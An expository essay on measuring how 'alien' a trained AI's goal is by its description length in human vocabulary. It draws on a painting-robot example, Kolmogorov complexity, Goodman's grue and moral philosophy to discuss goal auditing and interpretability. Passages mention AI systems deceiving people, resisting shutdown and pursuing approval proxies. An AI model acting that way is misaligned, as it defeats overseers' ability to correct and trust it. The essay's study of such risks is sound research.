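# Description length in human vocabulary as a measure of how alien a learned goal is

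## Two meanings of "alien goal"

Engineers train a neural network rather than writing out its behaviour. They choose a set of examples and a way to score the network on them, then run a procedure thatage adjusts the network's many numbers, called weights or parameters, step by step to improve the score. This does not settle what the trained system will pursue in circumstances unlike the examples, and several AI safety researchers expect it to pursue something "alien".

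The word "alien" is common in that literature but rarely defined. One possible definition uses description length, the number of bits or symbols needed to state something in a given vocabulary. A vocabulary here means a fixed stock of concepts and the ways of combining them ("and", "or", "not" and so on). A goal would then count as alien to the extent that its shortest adequate statement in human words is long. But calling a goal alien tends to conflate the claim that no human words could express it with the claim that human words could express it only as an enormous disjunction. Such a description has the form "A or B or C" and goes on for pages with no visible reason why the items belong together.

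### A robot let loose on a farm

Saying that a trained network has a goal means that, across many circumstances, its choices lead towards some outcomes and away from others, and that when one route is blocked it takes another. In the simplest case, the goal is the set of outcomes the system seeks. More generally, it is a ranking of outcomes. Del Rivo, in the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, points out that a goal also depends on the system's model of the world. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips needs something in its model that stands for paperclips, and Del Rivo concedes that we know very little about what makes part of a model stand for them. Questions about alien goals therefore lead quickly to questions about the system's concepts.

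In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The training does not guarantee that the AI cares about red barns. It might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner, bright colours, or, most likely, a collection of such things.

Their example can be extended. The barn was whitewashed, and the robot duly painted it red. The owner then leaves the robot alone on the farm for a winter week with plenty of paint. It paints the aluminium water trough and a snowdrift but ignores a door in white gloss, which looks to the owner much like the whitewashed barn did.

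If the robot's goal is inexpressible, no description in the owner's vocabulary, however long, specifies it. For example, two fence posts might match in every way the owner can describe, yet the robot always paints one and never the other.

On the list reading, the owner can describe the robot's goal, but only by listing everything on the farm that the robot would paint: the barn, the trough, a snowdrift, the chalk marks on the shed, and so on.

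Another possibility fits neither claim. Limewash, aluminium, snow and chalk all reflect ultraviolet light strongly, while red barn paint and ordinary white gloss absorb it. If the robot's camera registers ultraviolet, its goal may be quite simple, which is to cover whatever is bright in ultraviolet. The owner cannot see ultraviolet and has no word for it, and lacking this one concept makes a simple goal look like a long disjunction.

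These readings matter in an audit, an investigation of whether a trained system has goals its developers did not intend. If the goal is inexpressible, the auditor cannot write a true report of it. If the goal is a list, the auditor can report the items found so far, but finding each new item takes more work. If the goal is missing a word, the auditor has done most of the work once they discover the concept it would name. An auditor who has watched the robot for a week would have the same notes in the last two cases. Even if nobody has managed to shorten the list, a new word might still do so.

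### Why a list nearly always exists

The claim that a goal is inexpressible is the harder of the two to sustain. If there are finitely many situations, and for any two of them the vocabulary has a description that is true of one and false of the other, then the vocabulary can express the goal exactly. For each situation the goal includes, we can take descriptions that are true of it and that each rule out one of the other situations. Joining them with "and" gives a description of that situation alone. Joining the results with "or" then gives a description of exactly the situations the goal includes.

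If the farm has 1,000 surfaces and the owner has numbered them, any of the 2^1000 goals of the form "these surfaces end up red" can be stated with at most 1,000 yes-or-no answers, which is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Even a complete ranking of the surfaces by how much the robot would like to paint them needs only about 8,530 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orderings). The owner can therefore always list what the robot is aiming for, though the list may be tedious to read and explain little.

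An inexpressible goal must therefore break one of the two assumptions. It could treat differently two situations that the vocabulary cannot distinguish. This can happen with a narrow vocabulary. For example, if the owner may only use words for visible colour, two white tiles with different ultraviolet reflectance get the same description. But human vocabulary includes numbering, pointing and measuring. Any difference the robot responds to must reach it through a sensor or arise in its circuits, so people can record the difference and name it. A goal of this kind is inexpressible only while the vocabulary is held fixed, and adding a word turns it into the missing-word case.

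A goal could also be inexpressible if there were infinitely many situations. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, so they can all be listed in a sequence. The sets that can be formed from infinitely many situations are too numerous to list this way, so most of them have no description in any one vocabulary. But this result concerns sets in general, and a trained network is finite. Whatever set of outcomes it seeks, it has to distinguish members from non-members with the machinery it has.

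### Two gigabytes of arithmetic

That machinery puts an upper limit on the length of the description. A network with a billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Those numbers, plus a few pages of code for multiplying and adding them, completely describe what the network does with any input, and the description is written in arithmetic, which is clearly a human vocabulary.

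The size of the weights sets a high ceiling on description length, but that ceiling is far below the length of a bare list. A language model that reads 1,000 word fragments at a time, from a set of 50,000, has about 10^4699 possible inputs. A yes-or-no answer for each would take that many bits, and the weights hold 1.6 × 10^10. So no real network contains a patternless list covering everything it might encounter. If an auditor's disjunction threatens to grow longer than the weights, the weights themselves are a shorter description, and the problem is the auditor's choice of words. An even shorter description may exist, but no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given object (its Kolmogorov complexity), so any description people find gives only an upper bound.

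The weights also leave out much of what a statement of a goal should include. They determine what the network does given its inputs, but not how those inputs relate to things in the world. If the robot's network is fed a video of a simulated farm, its weights stay the same, but there is no longer a barn for its goal to be about. On an ordinary working day, the goals "no surfaces bright in ultraviolet" and "no bright ultraviolet pixels in the camera" produce the same brushstrokes. They lead to different actions only when the robot has the chance to paint over its own lens. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same ambiguity in chatbots in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of their supplement, where the training data fit "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you are being helpful" equally well. Stating a goal as a set of outcomes therefore requires a description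 of the sensors and surroundings as well as the weights.

Nobody can read 2 gigabytes of weights as a goal. The robot's owner can run the network and see what it does next, but the owner was already doing that. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, describes a more hopeful view. Olah, who led a team at OpenAI at the time, specializes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. According to Hubinger, who warns that the write-up is an interpretation, Olah imagines a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code people can understand. The code might be as big as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network and a person could follow any part of it. If Olah is right, a network can have a very long description in human terms and still be understandable in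 every part.

### Rules with exceptions

Between the bare list and the perfect rule lies the kind of description that people actually give, a rule that mostly works plus a list of the cases it gets wrong. Information theorists call this a two-part code, and its length is a plain sum:

length of description = length of rule + length of the list of exceptions

Say that the robot would paint 40 of the 1,000 surfaces. Ten bits are enough to name any one surface, since 2^10 is 1,024, so the bare list costs 400 bits. Now try the rule "it paints white things". Suppose the rule takes 50 bits to state and gets 15 surfaces wrong. The total is 50 + 150 = 200 bits, half the length of the list, and the saving is a measure of how much the owner has understood. Suppose the ultraviolet rule also takes 50 bits and gets one surface wrong, for a total of 60. An owner who has never heard of ultraviolet needs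 a definition first. If that costs another 100 bits the total is 160, which still beats "white things", and on the next farm the definition is already paid for. (The costs of the rules are made up, but the trade-off between them is general.)

So a new word is worth having when it shortens the list of exceptions by more than the length of its definition. All these figures depend on which words are in the starting vocabulary and so need no definition. The philosophers' invented word "grue" is the clearest example of this dependence.

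If an auditor reports the rule but leaves out the exceptions, the description fails to capture part of the system's behaviour, called the residual. The size of the residual in bits does not show how important it is, because the code uses 10 bits whether the misclassified object is a bucket or a sheep.

### Who expects alien goals, and in which sense

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that AI systems will have alien goals. Their argument starts from the point of the barn example, that training selects for behaviour and many different drives produce the same behaviour. They add an analogy with evolution. Squirrels hoard nuts without any idea of winter because natural selection could produce a hoarding instinct far more easily than a brain that plans for the cold. For similar reasons, humans evolved a taste for sugar rather than a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and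 Soares think that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, likewise favours whatever mechanism is easiest to reach and immediately useful, and that the resulting goals will look "pointless and alien" to us.

Yet they describe each of their examples in a few ordinary words (hoarding nuts, tasting sugar, flattering users), so none requires a drive that English cannot express. The goals are alien because they are odd things to care about and because there would be a great many of them. This is the list reading, or something close to it.

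Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to distrust short descriptions. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they describe ways an AI might satisfy the phrase "free people getting what they want". It could grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes. The phrase can be short between humans because they already share so much background, but the full statement would be very long for a system without that background. They allow for a shortcut, directing the system at humans and whatever they are trying to do, without listing the preferences one by one. In the terms used here, that replaces a long disjunction with a pointer. They think this is possible in principle but out of reach of present training methods.

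In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts their first premise, which he summarises as the claim that AIs will have "a complex tangle of strange alien drives". Developers begin by training a language model on a vast quantity of human writing, so the model needs concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before anyone tries to shape its motives. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to attach a desire to. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without being moved by it, and claims only that early understanding makes the concept more likely to end up structuring the system's motives. Researchers who look inside networks often find representations that people recognise, though Carlsmith notes a serious selection effect here. A representation that nobody recognises is hard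 to report. The misbehaviour recorded so far, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, has mostly served ends that are easy to name, like finishing the task or staying in operation.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about human text by arguing that the machinery for predicting many different people differs from the machinery for being one person. They also doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts their training text mentions, and suspect that this habit is a human quirk rooted in peer pressure and tribal life. So the two sides disagree about whether a language model's goals are built out of human concepts, but need not disagree much about whether it has those concepts. The disagreement about goals is the one that matters for description length, because a model could share our whole vocabulary and still have a goal that takes a million of our words to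 state. The evidence Carlsmith cites from inside networks bears mainly on the vocabulary. The record of misbehaviour bears on the goals and favours Carlsmith for now, though Carlsmith agrees that this could change fast.

Carlsmith also separates the claim that an AI will have alien motivations from the further claim, also implied by the phrase "alien drives", that it will have many diverse ones. It might instead have just one, some strange relative of "reward" that no human has a concept for. Many drives would have to be described with a list, whereas human vocabulary would have no word for this single one. Carlsmith uses a different test for human-likeness, which is whether the system behaves as a human-like one would in new situations, whatever its internal machinery. By that test, Carlsmith still finds it plausible that current systems would turn out quite strange if we really understood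 them.

Of these authors, John Wentworth comes closest to discussing length directly. Wentworth works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world favours certain concepts strongly enough for very different learners to converge on them. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) traces most of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky to this hypothesis and gives Yudkowsky's side of it a weight of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. The post first describes an extreme failure, in which human concepts can't be translated faithfully into the AI's internal language at all. Its example is a translation too long to fit inside the system, which makes inexpressibility a matter of description length and limited storage. Wentworth then calls even this an oversimplification, and expects that if the hypothesis fails, the translation will be long, so developers would need very high precision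 to instil it.

Wentworth translates human concepts into the AI's language, but an auditor has to translate the AI's concepts into human language, and the two descriptions can differ in length. Defining "furniture" in the vocabulary of chemistry would take volumes, while a furniture dealer can learn what "carbon" means in an afternoon. Similarly, our values might be very hard to represent in a system's language even if we could state that system's own goals in a paragraph.

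In a passage that Wentworth quotes from an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky calls the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and expects nothing inside it to translate well into human thinking, which sounds like inexpressibility. His reply to Wentworth is more specific. He says an AI may well have a recognisable concept of electrons, but he expects a larger mismatch for concepts about possible actions, and a much larger one for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For instance, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" and instead have categories for how far a problem yields to seven different kinds of method. Here he predicts that humans and AIs may each lack words for some of the other's concepts, and his example gives the gist of one such AI concept in a single English sentence. He adds that more of the disagreement is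 probably about whether present techniques can point an AI at a chosen goal at all, even when a fairly short translation exists.

In the chart of Olah's expectations that Hubinger describes, the simplest models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Interpretability then improves as the concepts become clearer. Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, for example. Around human-level performance, Olah expects interpretability to decline again as models start to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". A crisp concept is simple in its own terms, so this is again the missing-word reading. In 2019, this final decline was a conjecture about systems that did not yet exist. Hubinger suspects that it appears only because the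 chart assumes an unaided human interpreter, and that a person with AI assistance might still be able to understand the models.

Del Rivo takes up the same chart and asks which concepts would follow it. Everyday concepts like dogs and tables seem unlikely to turn alien late on, since the features people already use may be the best way to tell such things apart. Theoretical concepts seem very likely to, because physicists regularly replace theirs. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects a system's concepts to match ours best in the predictive description of nature and worst in whatever refers back to the mind doing the thinking. The two views are less opposed than they look, because Yudkowsky's claim covers concepts like electrons, from physics we already have, while Del Rivo is thinking of physics we don't have. But they would lead an auditor to expect difficulty in different places. If Del Rivo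 is right, a goal about barns and people should be fairly easy to put into words, even in a very capable system. On Yudkowsky's view, the barn may be easy to describe, but the owner's approval will be difficult.

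## The word "grue": how length depends on the vocabulary

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented two colour words. The definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives them, refer to some future date t:

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

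Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after t will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is.

The obvious reply is that "grue" is a contrived disjunction with a date in it, while "green" is a plain word. Goodman's answer was that this depends on where we start. People who grew up with only "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our words like this:

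- A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody does and it is grue.

The two pairs of definitions have the same form. Suppose that every basic word takes 10 bits, that "examined before t" counts as one word, and that "and", "or" and "not" take none.

| | Cost in English | Cost in the language of grue and bleen |
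|---|---|---|
| "green" | 10 bits | 40 bits |
| "grue" | 40 bits | 10 bits |

The owner of the painting robot has the same problem. A week of notes fits the goals "cover white things" and "cover white things until Saturday and black things from then on" equally well. The first goal is shorter in English, but the second would be shorter in a language with a single word for "white until Saturday, then black".

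Goodman argued that we rightly prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. The preference then depends on linguistic history, and a trained network has a different history from ours. The philosopher Richard Swinburne looked for an asymmetry outside language. You need to know the date to tell that something is grue, but not to tell that it is green. Swinburne's point is more useful to an auditor because it concerns mechanisms. A robot that has no access to the date, even indirectly, can't pursue a goal that changes on Saturday, whatever words we use for the goal.

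Description length depends on the choice of connectives as well as the choice of colour words. Four yes-or-no features distinguish 16 kinds of object, which can be sorted into members and non-members of a category in 2^16 = 65,536 ways. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, report the lengths of the shortest formulas for these categories. With nine connectives, no category needs more than 8 symbols. With only NAND ("not both"), some need 16, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35. All three languages can express every category.

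### The shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that seems to avoid this dependence by using computer programs instead of ordinary words. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. For the farm, x could be a string of 1,000 binary digits, with a 1 for each surface the robot would paint. A short loop can print the string if the robot paints every second surface, but if the digits have no pattern, the shortest program is little more than a print command followed by the string itself.

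The conditional form, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If g is a goal and H is the human vocabulary in some recorded form, such as a dictionary and an encyclopedia, then K(g | H) is the natural candidate for measuring how alien the goal is.

This notation also sharpens the idea of a missing word. For any new word w,

K(g | H) ≤ K(w | H) + K(g | H and w) + a small overhead

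because a program can always define w first and then use it. So if "ultraviolet" is cheap to define, K(g | H) was small for the robot's goal all along. Conversely, if K(g | H) really is large, no word with a cheap definition will rescue the description.

All this still seems to depend on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages L and M there is a constant c such that, for every x,

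|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for M written in L, that is, an L program that runs M programs. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest M program for x gives an L program that prints x, so K_L(x) is at most K_M(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the languages swapped gives the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. It doesn't depend on x, because each interpreter works for every program in the language it interprets.

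For very long objects, the choice of language makes little difference to the description length. Kolmogorov, in a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, uniquely defined. The novel has about three million characters, so an interpreter of a few thousand bits would hardly change the total.

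The constant matters more for goals, because their descriptions can be short. In the farm example, the competing descriptions took between 60 and 400 bits. *The possibility of constructing a relativistic space of information states* (2017) quotes a hope that, for natural choices of language, the constant will come to thousands or even hundreds of bits. Even hundreds of bits would be about as long as the descriptions we want to compare. If goal A has a shorter description than goal B in one language, the theorem guarantees the same order in another only when the gap exceeds 2c, because A's description can grow by up to c bits while B's shrinks by up to c. If c is 500, the gap has to be more than 1,000 bits.

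A language that reverses the order is easy to build. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes changing an existing language only so that one very short program prints the complicated string. The new language is still general-purpose, and the theorem still holds for it. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which develops a complexity measure for short sequences, calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for such sequences, because for any sequence, some machine makes it minimally complex. Such a language seems rigged, just as "grue" does, but the theorem gives no way to tell which languages are rigged.

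In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) calls grue a "small-n effect", meaning that the choice of vocabulary matters less as the things being described get bigger. That seems right, so the choice should matter little for the total complexity of a network with 16 billion bits of weights. But it can still matter for a goal that fits in a sentence.

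Aaronson also notes an exception that matters for lists. Translating into a less expressive language can make a description exponentially longer. Suppose the robot paints a surface whenever an odd number of ten features are present. With the word "odd", this takes eleven words, or 110 bits at 10 bits each. An auditor restricted to a list of "this and this and not that, or ..." needs a separate item for each of the 512 combinations with an odd count, and each item must mention all ten features, for a total of 5,120 words, or 51,200 bits. The list is this long because the auditor has a name for every feature but no word like "odd" for combining them.

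### What a new word costs

Take a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely words, at 10 bits each. Ignoring connectives again, a disjunction of 50 words costs 500 bits. The auditor could instead give the disjunction a name. The definition costs 500 bits once, and each use of the name costs about 10. (Strictly, there are now 1,025 words, so every word costs about 0.0014 bits more than before.)

| Times the disjunction comes up | Writing out the list | Defining a word |
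|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 bits | 510 bits |
| 2 | 1,000 bits | 520 bits |
| 10 | 5,000 bits | 600 bits |

So defining the word makes the description slightly longer if the auditor needs it once, but much shorter if the auditor needs it twice. Aaronson makes a similar point about a programming language that has no multiplication, only the strange function 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would use this function once to define multiplication and never think about it again. Likewise, a speaker of grue and bleen can define "green" and "blue" in 80 bits, and a whole treatise on emeralds would then be only 80 bits longer than the English one.

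Naming a list therefore doesn't shorten a report on a single goal of a single system. But if a second system has the same list, or the list explains a second habit, reusing the name saves almost the list's whole length.

But this saving doesn't show that the items belong together, since any 50 words would give the same table. "Bright in ultraviolet" is better than a nickname because its definition is much shorter than the list it replaces and covers surfaces that nobody has checked yet. An auditor can test for that by using the word to predict what the robot will paint next week. A word that came from listing what the robot painted this week won't help with that prediction.

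### Letting physics choose the words

Some vocabularies may match the structure of the world better than others. David Lewis, the philosopher most associated with this view, held that some properties are "perfectly natural" and that physics is our best guide to which ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* sets out his proposal for ranking the rest. Property F is more natural than property G if F has a shorter and less complex definition in a language whose basic words all stand for perfectly natural properties. This would break the symmetry between green and grue, because if we define both in terms of physics, grue should need everything that green needs plus a definition of blue and a date.

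Theodore Sider objected in 1995 that some definitions might be infinitely long. There may be no limit to the microscopic arrangements that make a surface green, in which case the definitions of "green" and "grue" in the language of physics are both infinite, and the two come out equally natural. Sider later became more optimistic that finite definitions exist, but thought that an adequate account would need other factors besides length. Verónica Gómez Sánchez argues that length gives the wrong order even for finite definitions, because being in pain is more natural than some properties with strictly simpler definitions. Lewis's language also needs connectives, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Natural Properties* point out that the choice of methods for building complex predicates may significantly affect the ranking. This is the same problem as with the 65,536 categories.

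Other philosophers doubt that any property is objectively more natural than another. They think calling green more natural than grue projects human interests onto the world. There is also a practical difficulty, since physics is unfinished and so nobody has the list of basic words.

Even if all of this could be fixed, Lewis's measure wouldn't tell the robot's owner how far a goal is from anything people care about or have words for, which is what the owner wants to know, though it might tell them how arbitrary the goal is. The encyclopedia gives being made entirely of carbon dioxide molecules as an example of a more natural property than being a cappuccino. By that ranking, a machine that filled the world with carbon dioxide would have a more natural goal than a machine that made coffee, and the ultraviolet robot would also score well.

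### Letting a language model choose the words

A more practical option is to take the vocabulary from what people actually write and measure length with a language model's probabilities. If a model gives an outcome probability p, a code based on the model can record that outcome in roughly log(1/p) bits (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*). The 10 bits per word above are the special case where each of 1,024 words has probability 1/1,024. A language model instead gives each next word a probability that depends on the words before it, so a predictable word might take a fraction of a bit and a surprising one 20 bits. Adding up the bits for each word gives a definite length for any description in English.

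Measuring a description's length by the probability a language model gives it settles on one vocabulary, and anyone with the same model can repeat the measurement. But the length depends on more than the goal being described. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "the robot wants to be helpful" a probability of one in a million and "the robot covers whatever is bright in ultraviolet" one in a trillion. Their lengths are then about 20 and 40 bits. The difference reflects how often people write such sentences, though the ultraviolet goal is arguably much simpler. Two phrasings of the same goal also get different lengths, and the ultraviolet sentence would take fewer bits at the end of an article on insect vision than at the start of a farm inventory. The length also depends on which model is used. If the auditor uses the probabilities of the system under investigation, a concept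 peculiar to that system might have a short description but mean nothing to a human reader.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) find that the description length of a neural network also depends on a choice, that of a prior, which specifies which weights count as likely in advance. They prove that description lengths under a large family of priors differ by at most an additive constant, but note that this constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. As with the invariance theorem, the constant can still matter when the data are simple.

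Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose replacing length with a measure of how easily a learner picks up a concept. In one experiment, neural networks received a scene and a made-up word and had to predict whether the word was true of the scene. For some networks the word meant "at least 4", and for others it meant "at least 6 or at most 2". The networks learned both meanings, but reliably learned "at least 4" faster. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also report that, across a wide range of such meanings, ease of learning is a better predictor than formula length of how closely a meaning resembles those that human languages express in a single word. The ranking of meanings by ease of learning is largely the same for LSTMs and transformers, two quite different network designs.

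That agreement is encouraging because no one had to choose a list of connectives to get it. An auditor could also measure ease of learning, by asking how many examples a person needs before correctly guessing the robot's next move. But Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledge that no order holds for all learners over all possible concepts. They hypothesize that general-purpose learners agree about the meanings that human languages use. An alien goal would probably fall outside that range, where there is least reason to expect agreement.

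### Short descriptions that nobody can find or use

Even if everyone accepts one vocabulary and one programming language, there is no general way to compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints a string x. To see why, imagine that a program of a million bits could compute K(x) for any x. We could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose K(x) is over a billion bits, and print it. The resulting program would be slightly over a million bits long, but it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print. So the original program can't exist.

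A failed search for a shorter description therefore doesn't prove that none exists. Better mathematics can't remove this limit in general, because Chaitin showed that any fixed, sound system of axioms has a threshold beyond which it can't prove that any particular string's complexity lies. An auditor can at most report the length in bits of the shortest description anyone has found for a goal, and how much searching was done.

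Exhaustive search does work in a restricted language. We know the shortest formulas for all 65,536 categories because a computer can try every formula up to 8, 16 or 35 symbols long. A finding that no shorter formula exists is solid, but it applies only to that language, and adding one word or connective could overturn it. It also helps that most strings are incompressible. There are fewer than 2^990 descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so of the farm's 2^1000 possible goals, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. If someone picked the robot's goal by tossing coins, the owner could safely bet that it was a bare list. Training doesn't select goals at random, so this tells us little about a trained robot.

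Searches sometimes miss short descriptions. Shaw and colleagues hand-built a highly compressible network that solved an algorithmic task and generalised well. It had a short description by their measure. But standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find such a solution when minimising the same measure.

A short description can also be useless because it takes too long to apply. For example, the robot might paint surface k exactly when binary digit 10^100 + k of π is 1. That rule takes a couple of lines, whereas the bare list takes 1,000 bits. But with standard methods, the time needed to reach a digit of π grows at least in proportion to its position, so checking a single surface would take more than 10^100 steps. The painting would look random to the owner, who couldn't confirm the rule even if told it.

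A more realistic example is any trained network. Given the training data, the training program with its settings and random seed is a fairly short description of the weights. It might take up 100 kilobytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for the weights, and it reproduces them perfectly if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. If H includes the text that the network learned from, K(g | H) can't be much more than the length of this description for any goal that the weights determine. But using the description requires repeating the whole training run, which only produces the weights again.

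For this reason Goldberg and colleagues regard unrestricted Kolmogorov complexity as an inadequate foundation for practical learning, and they survey time-limited versions. A typical question is whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. The limit suits trained networks, because a network chooses each action with a bounded amount of arithmetic and so can't compute remote digits of π. It also makes the complexity computable, since there are finitely many programs to try and each runs for at most t steps. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, so an auditor who wants a description that is both short and quick to apply can't expect to find it by trying them all.

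## Moral words defined without moral words

Philosophers have long searched for short, usable descriptions of what words such as "kind" and "cruel" apply to. These descriptions have to be purely descriptive, so they can't contain any moral words. The auditor has the same problem with a machine's concept instead of a human one. Both have a list of cases and want to know what the cases have in common, but their vocabulary lacks the obvious word for them.

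"Cruel" and "selfish" look like promising candidates because they partly describe the acts they are applied to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, someone who calls an act bad says very little about what it was like, whereas someone who calls it selfish says that the person gave themselves some priority over others. Philosophers call words like "selfish" thick and words like "bad" thin.

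### A definition that always exists

Frank Jackson argued in 1998 that every moral word, thick or thin, has an exact descriptive equivalent. The argument starts from supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. If one prank was cruel and another wasn't, something else about them must differ, such as what the victim felt or what the prankster knew. Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, quotes the rest of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

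1. Take a moral sentence, such as "Ann's prank was cruel", and consider every possible world in which it is true.
2. Describe each of these worlds completely, without using moral words.
3. Join the descriptions with "or", and call the result D.
4. Whenever Ann's prank is cruel, D is true, because D includes a description of every such world.
5. Whenever D is true, Ann's prank is cruel. Any world that fits one of the descriptions is descriptively identical to a world where the prank was cruel, so by supervenience it can't differ morally.

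Jackson applies the same reasoning to single words. It implies that "cruel" covers exactly the same acts as some set of descriptions joined by "or", and he concludes that moral properties are descriptive properties.

We could use the same method to list everything the painting robot would paint, but the farm had only 1,000 surfaces. Brandom asks how many disjuncts D would have. If particles could have been anywhere in continuous space, there are uncountably many possible worlds, and D is uncountably long. Jackson allows infinitely long sentences, but nobody can write one, and an infinite disjunction has no length in bits that we could compare with another description's. Brandom adds that the vocabulary must be rich enough to tell the cases apart, as it also had to be on the farm. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects to the supervenience premise, arguing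 that the conclusion follows only from stronger and more doubtful versions than the one Jackson cites.

Suppose that 50 yes-or-no questions capture everything relevant to whether an act is kind. There are 2^50 possible sets of answers, about a million billion, and some disjunction of them matches "kind" exactly. A table with a one-bit verdict for each set would fill about 140 terabytes. Even in this finite case, Jackson's argument establishes only that such a table exists and leaves open whether there is a shorter definition.

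### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that cruel acts needn't have anything descriptive in common, even though supervenience guarantees a descriptive difference between any cruel act and any act that isn't cruel. However many cruel acts we list, there may be no descriptive way "of grouping just such items together". Simon Blackburn called this shapelessness. A moral word is shapeless if nothing unites the things it applies to except that the word applies to them.

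McDowell imagines an outsider observing a close-knit community that admires a certain virtue. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) compares this outsider to an extremely disengaged anthropologist. If the community's word for the virtue tracks some descriptive feature, the outsider should be able to find that feature and predict how people will use the word in new cases, without trying to understand what they admire. McDowell doubts that this is always possible.

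Examples from this literature make the doubt plausible. Margaret Little says that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin imagines a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, or it might be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth, but sharing might still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. In the two-part code, every rule would need exceptions, which would need exceptions of their own.

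Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell thought that even if we coined a descriptive word for exactly the cruel acts, people might be able to learn it only by first learning "cruel". On this view, the outsider may lack more than a word, unlike the robot's owner, who could learn "ultraviolet" from a physics textbook without taking any interest in what the robot paints.

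R. M. Hare thought that an outsider who doesn't value kindness can still recognise the qualities other people call kind, and can predict that they will call a slightly different person kind too. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes the descriptive pattern whose existence is in dispute. McDowell also never claimed that the outsider must share the community's admiration, only that the outsider must try to make sense of it. Blomberg concedes that nobody has explained very clearly how making sense of an evaluation differs from sharing it. The difference matters to an auditor, who needs to understand a system's goal without coming to share it.

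Blackburn responded by accepting that some words may be shapeless and denying that this matters. He is a non-cognitivist, which means roughly that he thinks moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. McDowell had argued that non-cognitivists need a descriptive feature behind each moral word, since otherwise nothing would make its use consistent. Blackburn thinks consistency requires less. We should worry if we react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them, but the cases we react to in the same way needn't form a kind. His examples of shapeless words are "funny", "gross" and "divine", though he thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape.

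We could still describe "funny" briefly with a pointer, as whatever makes people laugh. The robot's owner could likewise write "it paints whatever makes this circuit fire", but would need the circuit to predict whether the robot would paint a new surface.

### Learning from a finite number of examples

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) appeal to how people learn moral words to argue against particularism. The version they attack holds that no principles connect descriptive facts with moral verdicts. They point out that descriptive information constantly changes our verdicts. We think it wrong that someone broke a promise, then right when we learn that this saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

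The main argument starts from how people apply a word to new cases. Nobody learns "kind" by meeting every kind act. If acts are described by their answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, someone who has met 1,000 acts has seen fewer than one in a trillion of the possible combinations. Yet people apply the word to new acts and mostly agree with one another. If the verdicts had no pattern, people could do no better than guess. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the acts must have something in common that learners come to recognize, though it may be enormously complex.

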